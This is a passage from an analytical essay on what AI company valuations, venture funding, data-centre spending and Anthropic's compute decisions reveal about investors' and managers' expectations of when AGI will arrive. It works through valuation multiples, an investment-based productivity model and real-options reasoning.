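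The subtraction works only if the three laboratories had the same chance of building AGI, would build it at about the same time, and would keep the same share of the proceeds. Safe Superintelligence had much less money to spend on computing, so its chance may well have been lower. In that case, more than $32 billion of OpenAI's price reflected AGI. But even the $32 billion may not have been purely a bet on AGI, because investors in Safe Superintelligence might have hoped to recover some of their money if a larger company bought it for its researchers, as S&P Global says has happened to other AI start-ups.

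A deeper problem is that products and AGI are not separate bets, because product revenue pays for computing, which makes AGI more likely. The post assumed that the two conflict, and predicted that within 12 to 18 months investors would slow progress by pushing laboratories towards profitable products and away from automating AI research. But coding agents, which are useful for AI research, sold very well, and by June 2026 Evans (2026) was writing about an "agentic coding revenue surge".

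The post also cites Nvidia, then worth $2.5 trillion, arguing that it would be worthless after AGI because AI could design chips itself. This is doubtful because Nvidia's shareholders would keep any profits made before AGI, which could be enormous if laboratories were racing to build it.

Later valuations are a partial test of the comparison. Conduction's *This is going to hurt* gives OpenAI's valuation after its funding round closed in March, and Anthropic's May funding announcement gives Anthropic's.

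| | 2025 post | March and May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260 billion | $852 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | $61.5 billion | $965 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI's value relative to Anthropic's | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The post attributed OpenAI's premium to its consumer brand, and that premium has disappeared. But the change fits the broader idea that investors were paying for ordinary business. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter. OpenAI's grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

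Investors might instead have decided that Anthropic was more likely to build AGI. The post noted that Claude seemed to lead in coding and that a superhuman coder might be the first step towards AGI. Either explanation would produce the same change in relative prices, because success in coding raises both revenue and the apparent chance of AGI. A new price for Safe Superintelligence would be more revealing, because if it had risen as fast as the other two companies' prices without any revenue, greater hope of AGI would be the obvious reason.

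### How much can revenue explain?

Anthropic's IPO price valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it earned $16.8 billion in revenue at an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that rate, annual revenue would be $67 billion and adjusted operating profit about $7 billion, so investors paid 22 times revenue and roughly 200 times profit.

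Investors can pay such high multiples without believing in AGI. Outlook Business puts the data company Palantir at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare at 41.6 times. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its offering price will be 30 times its 2026 revenue. Anthropic's multiple has also been falling. At the price in the 2025 post, investors were paying roughly 60 times its run rate at the start of that year.

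A stricter test is whether Anthropic could grow enough to justify its price. For investors who bought at the offering to earn 15 per cent a year, the company must be worth about $2 trillion by late 2028. Fortune (2026) calculates that this would require annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion at the average price-to-earnings ratio of large technology companies. With a profit margin of 30 per cent, revenue would have to reach about $200 billion to $260 billion, or three to four times the third-quarter rate. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reports that the company projects $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Revenue growth can therefore just about justify the price if Anthropic meets its forecast.

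OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is harder to justify. The same test requires revenue of $160 billion to $220 billion, at least four times its August run rate. Some investors evidently had doubts. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that it had to extend the round. If success is worth $10 trillion in ten years and the ordinary business is worth nothing, investors who accept $1.25 trillion but refuse $1.4 trillion put the chance of success between 51 and 57 per cent, with the refusal setting the upper limit. But they may have refused only because Anthropic's shares looked like better value.

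Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation is the only one discussed here that clearly exceeds what revenue growth could justify, since the company has nothing to sell. S&P Global raised a similar concern about spending in February 2026, when it said that the leading laboratories had committed to computing, energy and data centres worth multiples of even their most optimistic long-term revenue forecasts. Those forecasts have since risen, and the commitments may be easier to postpone than they appear.

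Analysts disagree widely about what Anthropic's business is worth. The valuation specialist Aswath Damodaran estimated $1.48 trillion shortly before the offering. His estimate assumes revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, within a range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, according to the Chinese news article *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (金融界, 2026). The research firm New Constructs thinks Anthropic may be worth only $144 billion, according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026). If Damodaran is right about the value of the business without AGI, only $20 billion of the offering price is left for AGI, which implies a chance of less than 1 per cent that AGI will add $10 trillion in ten years. If New Constructs is right, the implied chance is 55 per cent. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) argues that the inputs to such valuations usually matter far more than the mathematics.

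Damodaran's figure may already reflect AGI. No company today has revenue of $1 trillion a year, and Anthropic might be able to earn that much only if its models did a large share of the world's office work. An investor who forecasts that much revenue could therefore be assuming short timelines without mentioning AGI. Subtracting the forecast from the price would then remove the belief that an observer is trying to measure.

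Share prices also fluctuate too much for small changes to be informative. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares rose as high as $114.99 and fell to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The drop reduced the company's value by about $360 billion. If the prize were $10 trillion in ten years, that would lower the implied chance of success by 15 percentage points within hours.

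### Venture funding as a whole

AI companies raised almost as much venture capital in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as they did in 2025. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* counts $257.3 billion in 2021 and $258.7 billion in 2025. AI companies received 61 per cent of all venture capital in 2025, compared with 30 per cent in 2022. Their share was so much larger in 2025 mainly because total venture investment had roughly halved since 2021.

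The OECD's category is also very broad. It covers more than 33,000 companies, which the OECD identifies partly by keywords in their descriptions. Many of them could do well by selling ordinary software or computing services, so people can invest in them without having a view about AGI.

A few large deals make up a large share of venture funding. In 2025 the median deal was $5 million, while the five largest came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the money. Funding has since become more concentrated. Conduction puts start-up funding in the first half of 2026 at $510 billion, of which OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion, or 43 per cent. A sharp rise in venture funding can therefore reflect the decisions of a handful of investors, some of whom also supply the two laboratories or own shares in both.

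Investors have also become more selective. S&P Global revisited 14 start-ups that had been front-runners in generative AI at the start of 2024 and found that nine had stalled, judging by growth in their valuations. If investors mainly wanted a stake in any laboratory that might build AGI, they would probably have kept funding more of them. They seem to prefer a few leaders with fast-growing revenue, along with specialised companies in fields such as law and healthcare. But they may also favour the leaders because they think only those companies can afford the computing that AGI requires.

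### What would show when investors expect success?

How long investors tolerate losses may indicate when they expect success. Suppose a laboratory loses $20 billion a year and its backers hope for a gain of $2 trillion. By the threshold rule, continued funding shows only that they see at least a 1 per cent chance that another year will bring success. A decision to stop would reveal more, especially if they had agreed the stopping date in advance and nothing else had changed.

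Anthropic's shareholders may not face that decision soon. The company had $131 billion on hand before the offering, according to Mowshowitz, and the offering and the sale to its partners raised about $118 billion more. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, puts Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 at just over $8 billion, excluding one-off and non-cash charges. At that rate the money would last about 15 years, although Anthropic's commitments to buy computing could use it up much sooner. The company also reports an operating profit for the third quarter.

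A typical venture fund lasts about ten years, with possible extensions, and its managers must sell their holdings before it closes. A fund that started in 2026 and bought shares in an AI laboratory presumably expects to find a buyer for them by the late 2030s. It needn't expect AGI by then, since the shares can rise in value without it. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in May at a $965 billion valuation had made roughly 40 per cent on paper by the offering six months later, after allowing for the new cash.

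Sales by insiders could be more informative, because employees and founders know more about a laboratory's progress. In Anthropic's offering, existing holders sold 23.6 million shares worth about $2 billion, which was 2 per cent of the shares on sale and a tiny fraction of the company. The small amount may not reflect confidence, because companies usually restrict such sales and many employees may have had no opportunity to take part. An employee whose wealth is all in one company has good reason to sell some shares even if they expect AGI within three years, and more reason if they expect it to make money useless. Insider sales would be better evidence if people who were free to sell kept nearly everything year after year, or if sales jumped shortly after an internal result that outsiders hadn't seen.

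The most direct evidence about timing would come from comparing the prices of claims that mature at different dates, as on Kalshi. A laboratory's bonds have several maturities, but lenders don't share in the gains from AGI, so bond prices mostly reflect when lenders fear the company might fail. Options on its shares are more promising. An option to buy Anthropic shares at $400 is worth exercising only if the company's value rises above about $7 trillion. If such options were almost worthless when expiring in January 2028 but expensive when expiring in January 2029, traders would be expecting something dramatic to happen between those dates. However, exchange-traded options rarely run for more than about three years, so their prices couldn't show whether investors expect AGI in 2032 or 2040. The share price might also pass $400 long before AGI arrives, once enough investors came to expect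 it.

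## What does spending on data centres imply about expected progress?

Spending on data centres may be better evidence of expected timing than a share price. An AI chip may lose most of its value within a few years, so a company that buys chips needs them to earn money soon, whereas a share in an AI laboratory has no maturity date. The spending is also easy to follow, because most of it comes from Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. All five report their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) every quarter.

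Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use data-centre spending to estimate how much managers think AI's productivity has increased. They estimate a factor of about 2.7, from which they derive extra growth for the American economy of between 5 and 58 per cent by about 2030. Only the lower figure comes mainly from investment data.

### The spending figures

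| Year | Capital expenditure of the five companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | Company accounts |
| 2023 | $150 billion | Company accounts |
| 2024 | $226 billion | Company accounts |
| 2025 | $381 billion | Company accounts |
| 2026 | $755 billion | Mostly company guidance from early 2026 |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion | Wachter and Wachter's estimate |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had published forecasts for 2026. Microsoft doesn't put annual guidance in its filings, so its $175 billion was compiled from analysts' figures. Oracle's $65 billion combines its guidance for one financial year with an estimate for part of the next. No company had given a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated 2027 spending from signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth.

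The companies have since raised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the October guidance for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its current financial year, according to *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026). If about $75 billion of Oracle's spending falls in calendar 2026, the total for the five companies is now roughly $805 billion. The companies have promised increases for 2027 but given no figures. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest will probably spend $1 trillion that year, close to the $985 billion that Wachter and Wachter estimated for them.

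### From spending to a productivity jump

The inference starts from the assumption that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. In the paper, investors require a return of 15 per cent a year on AI equipment, which loses 25 per cent of its value each year. The last dollar invested must therefore bring in 40 cents a year.

If AI becomes more productive, the same equipment earns more, and companies can profitably add to it until the return on the last dollar is back at 40 cents. The paper's production function gives the amount they add. Output is z^(1−α) × K^α, where K is capital, z is productivity and α, capital's share of income, is one third. The return on the last dollar is then

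α × (z/K)^(1−α),

which stays the same only if K rises in proportion to z. If productivity doubles, companies want twice as much equipment.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. After a jump in productivity by a factor J, they would want 620J. In the simplest version of the model they close the whole gap in 2024, when $465 billion of the old equipment remains, and then spend 155J a year for three years on replacements. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 gives

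620J − 465 + 3 × 155J = 2,452,

so J is about 2.7. The required return doesn't appear in this equation, because it affects the desired stock equally before and after the jump. With the October figures and $1.1 trillion for 2027, J is still about 2.7.

J covers anything that lets companies earn more from the same equipment, such as a better AI model or customers who will pay more for an existing one, so it doesn't measure what AI systems can do. It also doesn't predict a date, because the economic model assumes that the jump had already happened by 2024 and that managers are responding to it.

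A single jump should produce a burst of spending that then falls back to replacement, but actual spending has accelerated. The estimate therefore depends on the last year included. The same method gives a factor of 1.4 for spending up to the end of 2025, 2.0 when 2026 is included, and 2.7 when the estimate for 2027 is added. If one instead adds up each year's purchases and subtracts wear, the companies will own about 3.5 times as much equipment at the end of 2027 as they did in 2022. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that spreading the spending out in this way implies a bigger jump.

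Managers might also be building for a jump that they only expect. In the model, a chance p of a jump in the coming year multiplies the desired stock of equipment by

[(1 − p) + p × J^(2/3)]^(3/2).

The table uses this formula to find other beliefs that would justify the same 2.7-fold increase in equipment.

| Chance of a jump in the coming year | Size of jump needed |
|---|---|
| Already happened | 2.7 |
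| 50% | 4.9 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 10% | 33 |

Wachter and Wachter avoid this ambiguity by assuming that managers saw almost no chance of a further jump before 2028. They call the assumption unrealistic and note that dropping it would lower their estimate of J. Without the assumption, we can't tell from the investment data whether a manager thinks AI has already become much more useful or sees a small chance of an enormous change next year.

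### Where the later jumps come from

To reach their higher growth figures, Wachter and Wachter add a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They don't derive these chances from spending up to 2027. They chose 50 per cent because it expresses the most uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. They chose the dates because forecasts exist for that period, and cite the Metaculus community's median date for AGI, which was about 2028 in March 2026. They also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gives a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. Dates based on the survey would be much later. The model's timing is therefore an assumption informed by forecasts and can't independently support them.

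After 2030, the yearly chance of a jump falls to about 4 per cent, a figure derived from share prices. S&P 500 companies pay yearly dividends worth about 1.06 per cent of their share price. The paper assumes that investors require a real return of about 8 per cent, the sum of the 2.7 per cent yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasuries and a 5 per cent risk premium, so they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year. A jump by a factor of 2.7 adds 169 per cent, so a 4 per cent chance of one each year gives average growth of roughly 7 per cent.

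This calculation attributes all the expected growth in dividends, including those of supermarkets and banks, to jumps in AI. The paper's analysis of interest rates assumes ordinary growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Subtracting that from the 7 per cent would lower the yearly chance of a jump to about 2.7 per cent. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, and counting those payments would lower the chance further.

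### Growth, interest rates and share returns

The growth figures in the paper's tables are in addition to normal growth, which would be about 19 per cent over the seven years from 2024 to 2030.

| Scenario | Jumps in 2029 and 2030 | Probability | Extra growth from AI | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
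| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

The abstract also gives growth of 58 per cent for the highest scenario, but the introduction gives about 40. The two figures probably refer to different stages. The paper assumes that companies close a third of the gap in equipment each year. Under that rule, growth would be about 40 per cent in 2030 and would reach 58 per cent only after companies had finished building.

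The moderate scenario is much less sensitive to the assumptions than the others. If half of the 2022 spending went on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and that half has stayed constant since, then the AI sector was half as large in 2022 but has grown faster, and J rises to 4.4. Growth in the moderate scenario doesn't change, because a bigger jump in a smaller sector adds the same output. Growth in the highest scenario more than doubles, to about 130 per cent, because the model assumes that later jumps multiply productivity by the same factor as the first, though nothing in the investment data shows that they would.

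Despite these growth rates, the effect on interest rates is small. The abstract reports that the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium, the extra return investors require on shares, by about 3 points. These figures assume fairly cautious investors and an economy that consists entirely of the AI sector. If AI's share of the economy instead stays at the level it reaches in each scenario, the safe rate rises by 0.2 to 0.6 points and the equity premium by 0.03 to 0.6 points. The rise is small partly because greater uncertainty offsets some of the effect of higher expected growth. The paper estimates that safer government debt might offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in Treasury yields. By this account, low bond yields are consistent with the companies' spending.

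The equity premium rises because shares do best when everyone is already rich, whereas in Chen's model AI shares are a hedge.

### Do companies stop at break-even?

A company may invest past the point where the industry as a whole breaks even. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by Dasgupta and Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes the whole market. Each competitor spends as if it might win, so together they spend too much. If half of the extra equipment in the model duplicates what a rival has built, J falls from 2.7 to about 1.8.

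Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if that company expected to be the only survivor. J is then 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. This confirms that each company is spending a lot relative to its own past, but it doesn't answer the objection, because five companies can each expect to win customers from the other four without expecting the industry to become more productive. A company might also spend to protect its existing profit. If Alphabet's managers feared that rivals with better AI would take $50 billion of yearly profit from its search business, spending that only preserved this profit could still be worthwhile.

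The break-even rule also treats managers and shareholders as one investor. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 121 per cent of the cash its business generated (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Its share price fell in July when the company raised its spending plans (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026). It fell again by nearly 13 per cent after the October results, partly because of disappointing advertising revenue (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes, so other shareholders can't easily stop the spending. But outside investors bought $28.7 billion of new notes and $12.4 billion of new shares from the company that quarter, so some were willing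 to fund it.

Suppliers and customers sometimes finance each other, which makes it harder to tell whose beliefs the spending reflects. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on OpenAI's commitment to use Amazon's chips, and Amazon's own investment in OpenAI may help pay for those chips. Alphabet has issued guarantees worth $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centres and power equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). A builder with such a guarantee needs confidence in Alphabet's credit more than in AI. Some of Oracle's customers pay in advance or bring their own chips, so its data centres contain more equipment than its reported spending would buy, 1.3 to 2.0 times as much at the peak according to Wachter and Wachter.

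Managers may also be wrong, as the builders of fibre-optic networks were in the late 1990s. That is a serious problem for using J to forecast growth, but a smaller one for learning what managers expect. Wachter and Wachter say their method identifies the jump managers believe in and can't establish that it happened.

Some departures from break-even would make J too low. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* lists market power among the assumptions the method requires. A company with little competition would build less than the break-even rule implies, to keep prices high. Shortages have a similar effect. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. But shortages also raise prices, and Meta cited higher component prices as one reason for increasing its budget in April. When spending rises because chips cost more, J rises without any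 increase in computing.

### Comparison with task-based estimates

Economists more often estimate AI's effect on growth by working out which tasks it can do and how much it saves on each. Daron Acemoglu used this approach in 2024 and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Even the gain in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario is nearly eight times as large.

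The two figures measure slightly different things, because part of the 5.4 per cent comes from the additional data centres. In the model, the first jump raises the AI sector's output by 93 per cent before companies add any equipment. Because the sector started at 3.1 per cent of the economy, this is equivalent to a rise of about 2.9 per cent in total factor productivity, four times Acemoglu's estimate.

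Surveys of executives fall between the two. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found labour productivity gains that varied by industry and were largest in finance and high-skill services. The *AI Survey Appendix* on the Richmond Fed's website gives an average gain from AI of 1.8 per cent in 2025 and an expected 3.0 per cent in 2026. Executives may overstate the returns on their own investments, and an average across firms isn't an average across the economy. Even so, if the gains are roughly right, Acemoglu's figure for a whole decade is too low. One likely reason is that a list of tasks drawn up in 2024 leaves out whatever AI became able to do later.

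The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that with technologies many industries use, heavy investment typically comes before productivity gains, so the gap between investment and measured productivity is inconclusive. Wachter and Wachter's closest historical parallel is the American railways. Railway owners eventually abandoned about 63 per cent of the track, but only decades after a boom during which income per person nearly tripled.

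### What asset life and lease length add

Asset lives can provide some of the timing information that J lacks. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. The table shows how much a dollar spent on each must earn each year to return 15 per cent, both if the income starts immediately and if it is delayed.

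| Asset | No delay | Three-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers lasting 6 years | $0.26 | $0.67 | $2.31 |
| Building lasting 30 years | $0.15 | $0.23 | $0.31 |

A five-year delay doubles the income a building must earn and multiplies the income servers must earn by almost nine. A company that expected AI to become profitable only in the mid-2030s might reasonably secure land and power now but would wait to buy chips. Heavy spending on chips in 2026 is therefore fairly strong evidence that managers expect substantial revenue before about 2031.

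In the model, the extra equipment that J implies must bring in about $420 billion a year after running costs, but this revenue needn't come from AGI. It is several times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies building the data centres also sell advertising and ordinary cloud computing. Amazon told investors in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Alphabet's results.

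A shift in spending from chips towards empty buildings and power stations would suggest that managers expected most of the demand to come later. Wachter and Wachter cite work by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh in which computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. Alphabet's 65 per cent is almost the same, so it seems to be filling data centres about as fast as it builds them.

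How long chips remain useful is uncertain. Wachter and Wachter assume four years. Microsoft and Alphabet raised their accounting estimates from four years to six, while Amazon cut its estimate from six to five for some equipment in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. According to 华尔街见闻's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), Oracle renewed or resold all the chip contracts that expired in its latest quarter at prices 20 per cent higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. This suggests that chips remain useful for more than four years, at least while they are scarce.

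Asset life also affects the jump, J. When Wachter and Wachter lower the yearly loss of value from 25 to 15 per cent, their formula gives a jump of 2.2 instead of 2.7, and growth in the highest scenario falls from 58 to about 39 per cent. They still keep 2.7 as their main figure at the lower rate, arguing that it represents a real change in productivity. This is hard to defend, since they calculated 2.7 from spending and an assumed asset life.

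Leases and purchase contracts extend further into the future than chips do. The five companies have committed to spend more than $3 trillion over the coming years, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Meta accounts for over $800 billion of this, and slightly less than half of Meta's share is for data-centre leases that haven't started and run for up to 30 years. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion in March to $924 billion in September.

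A 30-year lease on a data centre is weak evidence of what the tenant expects over the next 30 years. Landlords and their lenders often want long terms, and a tenant who expects AGI in 2029 may sign as readily as one who expects steady growth in cloud computing. A tenant who expected money to be worthless by 2035 would have even less reason to object to payments due after that. The lease's starting date is more informative, because a tenant with no use for the building by then would be paying for empty space. Meta will begin leasing a data centre in Texas in 2028 and another in Louisiana in 2029, at a combined construction cost of $41 billion. Its managers evidently expect to need much more computing in those years, though they may need it for advertising as well as for AGI.

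## Why might someone who expects AGI soon still hold back, or a sceptic still invest?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has some of the shortest AI timelines of any large-scale buyer of computing. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he wasn't buying far more computing. Amodei explained the decision with numbers, so we can separate his beliefs about AI from his other reasons for caution.

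### The trillion-dollar order

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, expected a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as a person would. He put the chance of this within ten years at about 90 per cent and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. Patel replied that such systems would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company expecting them soon should want the biggest data centre it could get. Yet Anthropic was spending less than some of its rivals. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced $50 billion of American data centres the previous November, while Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone.

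Amodei started from Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Reserving or building a data centre takes a year or two, so he had to decide in early 2026 how much computing to have by then. If he trusted the trend, he could order $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual computing bill.

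Amodei was more confident about the technology than about sales. He thought trillions in revenue might come one or two years after genius-level AI systems, or at a stretch five, because large companies adopt new tools slowly and new medicines need trials and factories. Patel objected that these systems could start their own companies or do AI research while customers made up their minds. Amodei thought that $1 trillion a year of computing would help research only somewhat more than $300 billion would, and that revenue arriving a year late would still destroy the company.

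Patel then asked about 2029, a date beyond even the slow end of Amodei's range. Amodei answered that the industry as a whole was already building on the scale his timeline implied. He estimated how much computing it was adding each year and put the cost of each gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

| Year | Computing added by the industry | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | $100–225 billion |
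| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | 100 gigawatts | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 gigawatts | $3–4.5 trillion |

The industry doesn't seem to be expanding as fast as in Amodei's figures. The five largest builders are on course to increase their capital expenditure by a little over a third in 2027, whereas construction nearly triples in his figures. For construction to grow that fast, either other companies would have to build most of the difference or each gigawatt would have to become much cheaper.

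Patel concluded that Amodei's position was compatible with believing AI is ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. "That's just not my view," Amodei replied. In the slowest scenario he found plausible, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

Patel and Amodei can both be right. Patel was describing which beliefs fit the spending, and a ten-year timeline does fit it, while Amodei was saying which of those beliefs he held.

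### What declining the order shows

Suppose buying computing for the early date gains 1 if the revenue arrives on time and loses 4 if it arrives a year late. The gain is modest because, in Amodei's example, $1 trillion of revenue only just covers $1 trillion of computing. Success would bring better research and more customers, but no immediate profit. By the threshold rule, the order is worth placing only if the chance of being on time exceeds 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent. If Amodei declines, an observer can infer that he puts the chance below 80 per cent.

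People with very short timelines would decline too. Someone might see a 60 per cent chance that the revenue arrives by the end of 2027, a 35 per cent chance that it arrives during 2028 and a 5 per cent chance that it comes later. Ordering for 2027 then has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 × 4, or −1, while ordering the same amount for 2028 has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.75. This person would therefore order for 2028 but not for 2027. The first year for which a company orders on this scale is roughly the year by which it is more than 80 per cent confident that the revenue will have arrived.

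The 80 per cent also applies to revenue, not to AGI. If Amodei saw a 50 per cent chance of the geniuses by the end of 2027, and a 30 per cent chance that enough revenue would follow immediately, the chance of both would be 15 per cent. The order would then make sense only if the gain from being right were more than five times the loss from being late.

How much computing a company orders can reveal more than whether it orders any. In a simplified model that Amodei gave Patel, $50 billion of computing used to serve customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar spent on computing therefore earns $2 of profit if customers want the capacity and loses $1 if they don't. A company that could survive any loss should keep adding to its order until the chance of selling the last dollar's worth falls to one in three. If it orders enough to support $300 billion of sales in 2028, its managers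 presumably see about a one-in-three chance that demand will be at least that high. But if unsold capacity costs the company four times what sold capacity earns, the same order implies that they see an 80 per cent chance of that demand.

### Ruin, credit and supply

If AI's big revenues arrive a year late, a company that has gone bankrupt waiting for them loses those revenues as well as the money it spent. Suppose the loss of 4 covers only the wasted money, and still being in business a year later is worth another 5. The full loss is then 9, and the threshold rises to 90 per cent. Believing that AGI is close can therefore make a company more cautious, since it has more to lose by failing just before AGI arrives. A company that repeats the gamble every year also has to win every time. With a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, it has only a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years.

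Fixed costs make financial ruin more likely. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay for its computing even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time.

Credit can also limit investment. In February, a bill of $1 trillion a year would have been about 100 times Anthropic's revenue, and it seems unlikely that suppliers would have built that much on its promise to pay. Credit seems to have become less of a problem during 2026. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. Small suppliers are still struggling, however. According to the analyst Nick Patience, up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's contracts with Nscale depend on financing that nobody has yet found, and Anthropic may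 end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a lease deadline.

Finally, suppliers couldn't have filled an order for $1 trillion of compute a year. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 67 to 100 gigawatts, about two to three times what Amodei expected the entire industry to add in 2027. Not ordering that much is therefore no evidence that Anthropic doubts AGI will come soon. Patel's question would have been harder to answer if he had asked why Anthropic didn't order 50% more compute than it did.

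### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* explains why companies turn down investments they expect to be profitable. If an investment can't be undone, a company that makes it today gives up the chance to see next year's news first, so the expected profit has to be large enough to make up for that.

A hypothetical data centre costs $100 billion, whether the company orders it now or in a year. In a year the company will know whether demand is strong or weak. A centre ordered now will be worth $200 billion at that point if demand is strong and $40 billion if it is weak. If the company waits and demand is strong, its centre will be worth only $160 billion, because rivals will have taken some of the customers. If demand is weak, the company won't build. The table uses a 60 per cent chance of strong demand and a 10 per cent discount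 rate.

| | Order now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Result if demand is strong | $200 billion | $60 billion after paying for the centre |
| Result if demand is weak | $40 billion | Nothing |
| Expected result next year | $136 billion | $36 billion |
| Value today | $124 billion | $33 billion |
| Cost today | $100 billion | Nothing |
| Expected profit in today's money | $24 billion | $33 billion |

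If the company had to order now or never, it would order whenever it put the chance of strong demand above 44 per cent. Because it can wait, it orders now only if it puts that chance above 70 per cent. Managers whose estimates fall between the two expect to make money by ordering now, but they hold back because they expect to make more by waiting.

The threshold of 70 per cent doesn't depend on how valuable strong demand would be. Let S be the value of a centre ordered now if demand is strong, and let H be the part of that value the company loses by ordering a year late. With amounts in billions of dollars, ordering now is better when

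Sp + 40(1 − p) − 110 > (S − H − 100)p,

which simplifies to

p > 70 / (60 + H).

The size of the prize, S, doesn't affect the threshold as long as a late order would still be worth placing, because the company that waits also gets the prize, minus the loss from being late, H. Patel's argument that human-level AI workers would be worth trillions of dollars is therefore weaker than it sounds, since Amodei could hope to earn much of that money with a later order. Patel's better argument was that a competitor might buy $1 trillion of computing first, which could raise H. If being a year late costs $80 billion in the example instead of $40 billion, the threshold falls from 70 to 50 per cent.

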